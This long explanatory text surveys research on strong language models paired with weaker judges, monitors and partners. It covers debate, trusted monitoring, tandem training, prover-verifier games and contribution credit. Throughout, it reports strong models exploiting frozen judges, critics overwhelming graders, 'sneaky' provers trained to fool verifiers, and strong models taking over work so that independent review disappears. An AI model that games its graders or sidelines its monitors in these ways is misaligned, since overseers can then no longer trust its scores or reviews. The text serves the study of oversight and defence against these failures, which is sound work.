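In the simpler setup, the strong model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In the debate setup, the same strong model also wrote a critique before the vote. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure progress but never for training.

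Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights never changed. A strong partner can therefore take over a frozen judge's work just by changing what the judge reads. With a critic, the judge kept reasoning through the solution, and its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

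Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts without debate and training on the correct answers. The 2-point gain is modest, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which training without debate did not. This matters because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

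Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues made each update a quarter as large for debate and gave the solver only about half of the training examples. These choices could have delayed a decline as well as an improvement. The higher peak suggests that the critic did more than slow training. Training equally slowly without a critic would separate the two effects.

More debate helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve a problem itself. Adding a critique made its verdicts more reliable, and adding a reply from the solver helped further. With both, the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and only a critique. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add little, perhaps because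 their most successful judges could check the work themselves.

The critic can also take over the judge's decision. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost all problems, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think training on debate will usually lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. But a short word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

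The judge limited what a truthful critic could achieve, because the strong model could identify errors that it had trouble getting the weaker judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions using the correct answers, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another critic, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly.

Other recent results are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that training on debate made the solver more accurate, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by selecting the best of several attempts. They found that a critique improved accuracy but that selecting better critics added little.

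### A strong team graded by a weaker model

A weaker grader can also supervise a team. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park trained teams of three 8-billion-parameter models to write code. A frozen 3-billion-parameter model read their discussion and code, then gave a score from 0 to 1. Training used only that score, while separate software tests measured whether the code worked.

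Park compared three ways of rewarding each agent: the team's whole score, the agent's own score from the grader, or credit for how much the agent changed the team's score. That credit was the team's original score minus its score when a new attempt replaced the agent's contribution.

| Reward for each agent | Grader's average score | Code that passed the tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
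| Separate score from the grader | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Credit for changing the team's score | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Rewarding each agent for its own effect on the score produced the most working code and the least overscoring by the grader. The results are averages over five training runs, but each evaluation used only 50 programming tasks and the project tested only one pair of model sizes. They are preliminary evidence that how reward is divided within a team can affect how well a weak grader supervises it.

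The grader was a weak check under every rule. Across all evaluations, it gave failing code an average score of 0.61 and working code 0.73. It gave failing code at least 0.5 on 40.5% of tasks, but gave working code less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. Its mistakes were therefore far more likely to help a team than to hurt it.

Park also concludes that few agents were lazy, but the evidence could mean the opposite. Replacing one trained agent in a team with its untrained version changed the grader's score by 0.03 or less on average, as we would expect if the trained agent had contributed little. The test also doesn't show whether each agent helped produce working code, because it measured the grader's score.

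### Trusted monitors and strong models that review their own work

A trusted monitor is a weaker model that reviews a stronger one's work. Developers choose it because they are more confident that it won't deliberately mislead them. Unlike a solver paired with a planner, a monitor is valuable partly because it is a different model from the one it reviews, so giving its work to the stronger model defeats the purpose, even if the stronger model would do it better.

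A cost target gives the strong model a reason to review its own work instead of leaving the review to a separate monitor. The monitor would have to read the work from the beginning, while the strong model already has it in context and can add a short review.

An accuracy target can have the same effect. Suppose a strong model makes 100 mistakes. A weaker monitor would catch 60 of them, but the strong model would catch only 30, because it tends to repeat the reasoning that caused them. The strong model catches 80% of other models' mistakes, so a test built from those would favour it over the weaker monitor, 80% to 60%. If it then reviewed its own work, it would miss 70 mistakes, while the weaker monitor would miss 40. Developers should therefore test a reviewer on mistakes made by the model it will review.

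Review can also shift to the strong model gradually. A developer might let the monitor pass the 10% of cases it finds hardest to the strong model, as in a cascade. If those cases contain half of the serious mistakes, the strong model reviews half of its own serious mistakes, even though the monitor still reviews 90% of the work. A developer who tracked only the share of cases the monitor handles would miss most of the loss of independent review.

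Even the most capable models produce work that needs review. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people, and the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Neither round tested how well the same models or a weaker monitor would have reviewed the work.

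Using another copy of the strong model as the monitor may not restore the independence the system lost. Carro and colleagues gave some judges true beliefs about a subject and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate in panels of three. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was wrong but outnumbered adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up the correct answer 18.7% of the time and adopted it 25.8% of the time.

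Larger panels of copies did not solve the problem. Discussion lowered the accuracy of seven copies from 50.9% to 48.1%, while it raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personal background in its instructions, so the improvement may not come only from using different models.

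## Training a strong model to stay usable by a weaker partner

A weak model can check or continue a strong model's work only if it can follow that work. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it gives the strong model no incentive to make its work easy to follow. In tandem training, a weak model writes part of every training solution, so the strong model is rewarded only when its partner can continue its work.

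The most accurate models are not always the easiest to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off correct solutions from 12 open models at various points and had two small models finish them. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th at helping the small models reach the right answer. Across the 12, accuracy and usefulness to the small models had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both.

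Newer models still lose information when they hand work over, even to an equally capable partner. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on learning how unfamiliar worlds work. For four of them, a chain of eight agents passing notes ended up doing about as well as a single agent with its own memory had done after four attempts.

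A good handoff can help a lot without special training. In the maze experiments of *The Collaboration Gap*, o3 wrote only the opening message, and a copy of its weaker partner then took its place. That message substantially improved the weaker models' results, even though o3 had seen only part of the map and couldn't give them the solution. In it, o3 set up a shared coordinate system, so its partner mostly had to follow instructions. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

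### How tandem training works

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, adapted the method from chess. The weak model is frozen, as the subagents of Kimi K2.5 were, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Both models read the problem and the solution so far.
2. A coin toss decides which of them writes the next word.
3. They repeat this until the solution is complete.
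4. A program checks the final answer.
5. If the answer is right, training makes the strong model more likely to write that solution. If it is wrong, the solution is discarded.

Here the strong model doesn't control when its partner replaces it, whereas an orchestrator can decide not to call a subagent. If a fair coin flip decides which model writes each word, the strong model has about a one-in-a-million chance of writing any given run of 20 words by itself.

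In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Julie spends $8 on green lettuce and $6 on red lettuce, at $2 a pound. The task is to find how many pounds she bought. Suppose there is only one handoff. If the strong model starts with "Julie spent 8 + 6 = 14 dollars, and each pound costs 2 dollars, so she bought", a weak model can easily finish with "14 / 2 = 7 pounds".

Now suppose the strong model starts with just "4 +", because $8 buys 4 pounds of green lettuce. The weak model might add the 6 from the question and answer 10. The strong model would have finished with "4 + 3 = 7" by itself, so ordinary training would reward both openings. Tandem training would reward only the one the weak model could continue correctly.

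### A specialist paired with a general model

West and colleagues used two versions of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. The strong model was trained specifically on GSM8K and solved 39% of the test problems. The weak model was a general chat model and solved 24%. The strong model also put its calculations in double angle brackets, a notation from its training data that the weak model didn't normally use.

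Within 20 updates of tandem training, the share of the specialist's answers containing the brackets fell from 99% to zero. Its accuracy was 33% by then and later settled at around 30%, still above the weak model's 24%. When the specialist trained on solutions it had written alone, the brackets stayed in 99% of answers, but accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%. The weak model's participation therefore removed the notation, while much of the lost accuracy came from the basic training method. West and colleagues suspect that discarding wrong solutions left too many easy problems in the training data.

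A modified version also learned from wrong solutions and gave less weight to the weak model's words. It kept accuracy at about 40% and still eliminated the brackets.

These results don't show that the specialist learned what its partner could follow. In the main experiment, training reinforced every word of a correct solution, including the weak model's, so the specialist could have dropped the brackets just by imitating its partner. The comparison with solo training can't rule this out, because the solo solutions contained no words from the weak model. The modified version can't rule it out either, because it still gave the partner's words a fifth of the normal weight.

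The specialist also changed languages to match its partner. It stopped using English within 50 updates when the weak model worked in German, French or Serbian, but took 80 with Bulgarian. Switching could lower accuracy. With a partner working in French, the specialist's accuracy settled at 22–24% under the basic method, though it stayed above 30% under the modified one. In other tests, two general models started in different languages, and the one being trained switched briefly to English before adopting its partner's language. Solutions that began in a mix of two languages tended to succeed more often if they continued in English.

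### Ways around the coin toss

The strong model can still take over if it can delay the coin toss that decides which model writes next. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the models could switch only at the end of a sentence, the strong one could keep control by never ending its sentence. Avoiding a new word is harder, but a long formula may contain no word breaks. Jiao and colleagues therefore added another coin toss after 32 tokens without a break. In early runs, this limit had prevented one model from monopolizing the solution.

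The weak model could also write half of the words without doing half of the reasoning. The strong model could learn to correct its partner's mistakes instead of writing more clearly, or it could make the important decisions and leave the weak model to fill in predictable words. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct joint solution doesn't prove that the weak model understood the strong one.

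The original chess experiments show how a team can improve without the strong player giving its partner more help. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess engines with Maia, an engine that imitates weak human players. A coin toss before each move decided which teammate played. The opposing team paired Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine.

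Hamade and colleagues built three engines that took the weak player into account, and all three beat Leela's team. The best one looked two moves ahead, allowing for who might play each move, and won 66.5% of the points. In ordinary chess against Leela, that engine won only 14.0% and the other two won 12.5% and 0.5%, so playing well with a weak partner was a different skill from playing well alone.

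Some of the advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The engine whose training was closest to tandem training had learned by playing in these teams. It set such traps but gave its own partner no more immediate help than Leela did. Two language models solving a problem have no opponents to trap, but their joint score can still improve for reasons other than clearer communication.

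The learned skill also depended on the partner's style. The engine trained with Maia lost when Maia was replaced by a weakened version of another engine, Stockfish, even though the two weak players were about equally strong. A language model trained with one weak partner might likewise be hard for a different one to follow.

### Tandem training on harder mathematics

Jiao and colleagues tested tandem training on competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. The weak partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the strong model became more capable than its partner only as it improved during training. Training updated the strong model only on words it wrote itself, so it could not just copy its partner's.

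After training, the two models took turns writing whole steps of a solution. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, averaged over four benchmarks. Two of the versions used ordinary GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the weak model's word choices.

| Training | Strong model alone | With the weak model | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
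| GRPO with a small penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a large penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training made the strong model easier to work with and barely lowered its solo score. The large penalty also made handoffs safer, but mainly by restraining the strong model.

But the ordinary model lost only about 3 percentage points when the weak one wrote half the steps, so there was little to recover, and the capability gap between the two was probably small. A larger gap would be a harder test, because the weak model would make more mistakes of its own.

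The tandem-trained model used more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "this gives", while the GRPO model used more headings and bold labels. Each tandem training step took about twice as long as a GRPO step because both models had to process every word. But tandem training reached its best version in fewer steps, so its total time was 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

### Letting another model finish the solution

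A simpler method has the strong model write a full solution, cuts the solution short, and checks whether another model can finish it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with a frozen 3-billion-parameter partner. A correct answer from the partner earned ten times as much reward as a correct answer from the strong model. The strong model scored slightly higher than with ordinary training: 77.0% versus 76.2% on MATH-500, and 92.0% versus 89.4% on GSM8K.

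This reward allows takeover. The cut came at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, so the strong model could solve the whole problem in the first 30% and use the rest to check its work. The weak model would then only have to copy the answer. Researchers could test for this by measuring how often the answer appears before the cut. Roytburg and colleagues did a similar check in their own tests and found that excluding fragments that already contained the answer changed the rankings only moderately.

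In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when other models that continued its reasoning reached the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. This lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points for a Phi-4 model. Additional training on correct answers more than made up the loss, although both models still scored 1 to 1.6 points below versions trained only for accuracy. All the models were about the same size, so the experiment didn't test a large capability gap.

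### Prover-verifier games

A weak model may need only to check a solution, not to continue it. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a smaller one (the verifier) can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics in repeated rounds:

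1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that do.
4. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so the same tricks become less effective.

Unlike the frozen judges in the debate experiments, the verifier learns to resist deception.

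The game also made solutions easier for people to check. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on less optimized ones. When the model was trained with the prover-verifier game instead, their accuracy improved over successive rounds of training.

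The method worked with smaller verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier and prover had used equal compute, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, perhaps because a sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

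### The accuracy cost

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check. The model they trained to write easily checked solutions gained half as much accuracy as one trained solely for correct answers. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the checker.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tested this idea with Llama-2-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Kim and Lee trained a solver for accuracy, froze it, and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. When the solver was wrong, the reward discouraged the translator from making the solution convincing.

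The table shows how much several methods reduce accuracy. The figures come from different models and tests, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared with each other.

| Method | Trained only for correct answers | Trained to be usable or checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tandem training, Llama-2-7B | 34% | About 30% |
| Tandem training, Qwen3-4B, four attempts | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| Reward when a smaller model can finish, MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
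| Original prover-verifier game | 80% | 60% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The 20-point loss in the original prover-verifier game is therefore not inevitable. Kim and Lee also ran their own version of the ordinary game, which scored only 22.3%, compared with the translator's 56.9%. Much of that difference may be because the game's prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

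Separating the solver from the translator also means that the checker sees a rewritten argument, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. And the weak model can't take over partway through, because the solver has already finished.

### Does the weak model keep a role?

In both studies of tandem training in language models, the training kept the weak model able to take part but gave developers no reason to keep using it, because the finished strong model can work alone. On competition mathematics, the strong model solved 54.9% of the problems by itself and 54.7% with its partner, so the weak model did not improve accuracy. The two models were also the same size, so using the weak one would not have reduced the compute needed for each word.

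Clearer handoffs may not prevent a takeover. In the earlier worked example, the strong model succeeded 90% of the time and 5% of handoffs failed. If tandem training eliminated those failures, the gain from taking over from an equally capable partner would fall from 4.5 percentage points to zero. With a partner that succeeded 70% of the time, the gain would fall only from 23.5 points to 20. If developers then trained that pair on a shared reward, without forced handoffs or a penalty for computing, the strong model would still have a reason to take over.

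A verifier is more likely than the weak partner in tandem training to keep its role, because a verifier is useful for checking work it did not produce. Developers can keep using it after training ends, when the weak partner no longer has an assigned job.

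## Measuring and rewarding each model's contribution

ReMA's average accuracy rose slightly during training while its solver went idle, so developers can't rely on a pair's score to detect a takeover. They need to measure how much of that score depends on the weak model. The simplest way is a removal test, in which they run the system without the weak model, or with a trivial substitute, and see how much performance falls.

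### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The size of that fall is the model's leave-one-out value:

leave-one-out value = score with every model − score without this model

Suppose a strong model solves 80% of problems alone, a weak model solves 50% alone, and the pair solves 82%. With neither model, the score is zero. The weak model's leave-one-out value is 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02, and the strong model's is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. These values add up to 0.34, so they don't divide the pair's full score of 0.82 between the models.

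The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, does divide the whole score. To calculate it, add the models one at a time in every possible order and average what each one adds. The weak model adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second:

weak model's Shapley value = (0.50 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.26

strong model's Shapley value = (0.80 + 0.32) ÷ 2 = 0.56

By this measure, the weak model contributes nearly a third of the total, although removing it would lower the score by only 2 percentage points. Most of its Shapley value comes from how well it would do alone, but it never works alone in normal use. If the weak model did nothing and the pair's score fell to 0.80, its leave-one-out value would be zero, but its Shapley value would still be 0.25. The Shapley value can therefore hide a takeover, though it is more informative if the strong model is sometimes unavailable and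 the weak one has to work alone.

Leave-one-out values also take less computation. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional RL* that a system of n models needs n + 1 evaluations for leave-one-out values and 2ⁿ for exact Shapley values. For eight models, that is nine evaluations instead of 256.

A model's solo benchmark score is a poor substitute for either measure. Feng and colleagues compared models' solo scores with their leave-one-out values across five groups of models and three families of collaboration methods. They found no statistically significant relationship in 12 of the 15 combinations and a weak one in the other three.

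### When a low value is harmless

A leave-one-out value near zero doesn't prove that a model is idle. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents give the same perfect answer, and the system scores 14 points if at least one of them is present. Removing any one agent doesn't change the score, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero. Each agent's Shapley value, however, is 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7.

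*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found redundancy in a team of five agents doing office tasks. Two of them had the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second added nothing to the first. Most of the team's leave-one-out values were close to zero, and they ranked the agents quite differently from Shapley values. Across the study's benchmarks, however, the two rankings agreed fairly well on average. All the agents used GPT-5.4, so the redundancy did not come from a capability gap.

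Test scores can't always distinguish a redundant model, which may be a useful backup, from an idle one, which uses resources without contributing. Suppose that early in training a strong model scores 0.60 alone and 0.75 with its weak partner, and that later it scores 0.80 with or without the partner. The later scores are consistent with the weak model copying the strong one's answers, but also with it working through each problem as carefully as before while the strong model has learned to solve the same problems.

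Reading the transcripts can help to tell them apart. Developers can check which model first states the answer and whether the weak model shows any working. Repeating the tests during training shows how the weak model's contribution changes over time. If its leave-one-out value was 0.02 from the beginning, it never had much to add. If the value fell to 0.02 from 0.15, transcripts from before and after the fall may show why.

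### A sequence of tests

A developer could test a pair in this order:

1. Remove the weak model and have the strong model do the whole task.
2. Restore the weak model's role but replace its output with a blank, then with output it wrote for a different problem.
3. Put the strong model in every role.
4. Repeat these tests on several saved versions from training, and test each model alone each time.

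The two replacements in step 2 are more informative together than separately:

| Score with a blank | Score with another problem's output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The strong model ignores the weak one's messages |
| Unchanged | Falls | The strong model reads the messages but can manage without them |
| Falls | Falls | The strong model relies on the messages |
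| Falls | Unchanged | The blank itself disrupts the strong model |

The result in the last row is possible because a model that has rarely received a blank may handle it badly. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that deleting an agent's message changes what later agents read in a way that can distort estimates of the message's value. Running more attempts doesn't remove the distortion. Output from another problem looks normal, but it may mislead the strong model. Both these replacements and the attention-blocking measure used on ReMA detect influence, but the replacements measure its effect on the final score.

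If the weak model gives the final answer, blanking its output leaves no answer to score, so the developer has to let the strong model answer instead. Removing an orchestrator causes a similar problem, because the whole system may stop working even if another model could have filled the role. In teams with an orchestrator, Lu and colleagues found that removal tests attributed most of the value to a few agents, while tests that replaced each agent's model spread it more evenly.

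Step 3 separates the effect of the role from the effect of the model filling it. If the score falls in step 1 but doesn't rise in step 3, the role is useful and the weak model fills it as well as the strong one would. If the score rises in step 3, the weak model is lowering accuracy, and a shared reward based on accuracy rewards the strong model for taking over.

Detecting a small difference requires a large test. On 500 problems, a gap of 2 percentage points is ten problems. Suppose the weak model's presence changes the result on 50 of the 500, 30 for the better and 20 for the worse. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance would typically produce a difference of about seven. With 2,000 problems and the same proportions, the difference would be 40, compared with about 14 from chance.

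Asking a judge model to predict how a team would do without one of its members takes less computation than running the reduced team, but Lu and colleagues found the predictions unreliable. On crafting tasks based on the game Minecraft, they were wrong in 30–52% of cases, usually because the judge predicted success where the reduced team failed. A more capable judge was not consistently more accurate.

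The tests should also cover everything the weak model is supposed to protect. Lu and colleagues took a team of medical agents running on GPT-5-mini and switched the safety reviewer to Qwen 3.5 27B. The team's diagnostic accuracy fell by only 1 percentage point, but its score on a medical ethics test fell by 8. A developer who tested only accuracy would have concluded that the choice of reviewer hardly mattered.

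### Counterfactual credit

Developers can also use a model's measured contribution as its reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe an earlier method called difference rewards:

difference reward = team score − team score if this agent had taken a default action

The default that replaces an agent's step might be a blank message. Suppose a team earns one point for each of two independent steps, and each agent does one. If the agents share the team's reward, an agent gets 1 point whether only its own step is correct or only its partner's is. Subtracting what the team would have scored without the agent's step leaves 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the partner did. The agent can therefore learn from fewer attempts, which could help a weak model whose partner's results would otherwise obscure its own.

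Choosing a default action can be difficult. COMA, Foerster and colleagues' method, instead subtracts the average expected score over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them. A separate network, called a critic, predicts those scores. This works when an agent has a short list of possible moves, as in the StarCraft battles they tested, but a language model could write too many different messages to list.

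Chen and colleagues sample a few alternative messages instead and run the rest of the task from each one. They trained a pair in which one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. For each problem, the method samples two plans and four solutions from each plan. If the first plan leads to three correct solutions and the second to one, their average scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first plan gets an advantage of +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. The method compares each solution only with the others written from the same plan.

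When both agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on MATH500 to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when every message in an attempt received one shared score. The estimates also ranked alternative messages much better than a critic trained on the same data. With four runs per message, their correlation with a more thorough reference was 0.69, against 0.29 for the critic. But the estimates became less reliable in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the runs for the opening message into two halves, the correlation between the halves' rankings was 0.64 in chains of two agents and 0.01 in chains of ten. In the longest chain, the choice of opening message made too little difference for the alternatives to be ranked reliably.

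Methods like this are still uncommon. In May 2026, Zhang found that only one of the 84 papers and systems in a collection explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages. It was an earlier version of this work.

### Why the incentive to take over remains

The term subtracted in a difference reward doesn't depend on what the agent did. If one agent changes its action while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, its difference reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team score. A joint policy that gets the highest team score remains the best one, because no agent can gain by departing from it. Wolpert and Tumer (2011) prove a version of this result in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. They also point out that an ordinary shared reward has the same property, so subtracting the term must help by making learning easier.

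In the earlier worked example, takeover succeeded 90% of the time and delegation to a weak model 66.5%. Suppose the weak model would succeed 50% of the time if the strong one sent it a blank plan. The strong model's difference reward is then 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for taking over and 0.665 − 0.50 = 0.165 for delegating. Taking over still earns 0.235 more, as it did with the shared reward.

If the strong model has already solved the problem, counterfactual credit gives the weak model zero for copying the answer, instead of a share of the team's success. Replacing the copy with a default that leaves the strong model's answer in place would not change the result. But a careful recalculation that reaches the same answer also earns zero. The method of Chen and colleagues has the same limit. If a plan contains the whole solution, it gets the highest possible score, but all four replies succeed and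 none beats the others, so the second agent learns nothing from that plan.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested such credit on a "thinker" that reasons about a problem and a solver that answers it. The thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solver's score without help. On MATH500, four base models trained with GRPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with this credit than with a shared reward, but other results were mixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the 40 problems of AMC23 fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. Each result comes from a single run. The method takes reward away from thinkers that add nothing, but it gives the most credit for solving a problem that the solver would have missed, so a thinker can earn high credit by writing out the whole solution.

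Li and colleagues also tested removing the thinker from three trained pairs whose thinker and solver started from the same model. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points for the pair built from the smallest model and by 1.4 and 1.6 points for the other two. They take this as evidence that the solver still used the thinker's message, but the two smaller drops amount to seven and eight problems, so the evidence is strong only for the smallest model.

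Their most relevant experiment for takeover paired OLMo 3 7B with the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training method here was GSPO, a relative of GRPO:

| Pair | MATH500 before training | After training on a shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two 7B models | 82.6% | 87.0% |
| One 7B and one 1.5B model | 73.6% | 87.2% |
| Two 1.5B models | 54.0% | 57.8% |

Having the small model as a partner lowered accuracy by 9 points before training but no longer did afterwards. The 7B model may have taken over, learning to do nearly everything itself, or the small model may have learned to contribute without getting in the way. The published removal test doesn't include this pair, so it can't show which happened. Counterfactual credit gave almost the same accuracy, 87.0%.

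### Compositional RL

*Compositional RL*, published in October 2026, shows that one kind of counterfactual credit makes no difference at all. Feng and colleagues wanted to train a model to increase its leave-one-out value in a system whose other models are frozen. For each question, this would mean subtracting the score that the partners get without it. But group-relative methods such as GRPO already subtract the group's average, so the partners' score cancels out:

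(reward − partners' score) − (average reward − partners' score) = reward − average reward

Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the partners alone would average 0.6. The ordinary advantages, before scaling, are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting 0.6 from each reward first gives 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, which average −0.1. Subtracting that average gives the same four advantages. They still match after dividing by the standard deviation, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread.

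This means Feng and colleagues never have to run the partners alone. But it also means that rewarding a model for its leave-one-out value is the same as rewarding it for the system's score, so a strong planner trained this way with a frozen solver would have as much reason to take over as before.

The method did produce useful partners. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B with three larger frozen models on eight tasks, including science questions, writing fast code for graphics chips and designing drug molecules. They used three ways of combining the models. The table gives the system's average score over the eight tasks, out of 100:

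| How the models work together | Untrained | Best alternative method | Compositional RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the answers and merge the best | 57.2 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 57.4 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Run several models and select an answer | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

Compositional RL had the best result in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, and it improved on the untrained model in all 24. Training the model on its own answers was less dependable. In one case, it raised the model's solo score on a multilingual test by 6.2 points but lowered the system's score by 3.6.

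Because the partners were frozen, their score without the trained model stayed the same, so every point the system gained also raised the trained model's leave-one-out value by a point. Some of the gain may have come from the trained model getting better at the tasks, since its solo score rose by 5.3 points on average. The comparison also doesn't show what happened to the partners' own leave-one-out values. If the system came to rely mainly on the trained model's answers, those values would have fallen, and the reward would have encouraged that reliance.

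A smaller model can still contribute when its partners are much larger. Training one with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as frozen partners raised the system's score on the graphics-chip task from 17.4 to 25.4.

### Remedies that change the objective

Discouraging takeover requires either rewarding something other than the team's result or limiting what the strong model can do. Collaboration bonuses for orchestrators and cost-based tie-breaks for routers change the reward, while random handoffs in tandem training limit the strong model's control.

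Another approach is to withhold the reward from agents that don't appear to have helped earn it, as Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) did in *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, and at least two agents have to catch a prey together. An agent received the reward only if it could see a prey just before the capture. Agents trained this way took part more evenly and learned the game sooner than agents that all received the full reward.

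Pina and colleagues wrote that rule by hand, using what they knew about the game. They also trained a network to detect causes automatically, and it agreed with the rule 68% of the time in the hunting game and 67% in a tree-cutting game. Most of its mistakes gave credit to agents that the rule would have excluded, which does no more harm than an ordinary shared reward. But these figures measure only agreement with the rule, and an agent can see prey without helping to catch it. An agent could therefore learn to stay close to the hunt without joining in. A similar rule for language models might reward a solver just for writing something before the correct answer appeared.

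Influence bonuses reward an agent for changing what another agent does. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the second agent's action probabilities after the first agent's actual move with their average over other moves the first agent could have made. The bonus grows with the difference. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that the bonus measures a change in another agent's behaviour, while counterfactual methods such as difference rewards measure an agent's contribution to the result. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the bonus is the same whether or not the influence benefits anyone.

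An agent can therefore influence its partner without being useful. In the ELLIPSE problem, a solver could choose at random whether to tell the planner to count the E's or the L's first. If the planner always obeys, the message determines its next step, and the influence, measured as a KL divergence, is ln 2, or about 0.69. The order has no effect on the answer. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus would be about 0.07, more than three times the weak model's leave-one-out value of 0.02 in the example at the start of this section. Influence bonuses can still help, as one seemed to in Dr. MAMR, but developers need a removal test to find out whether the influence improved the results.

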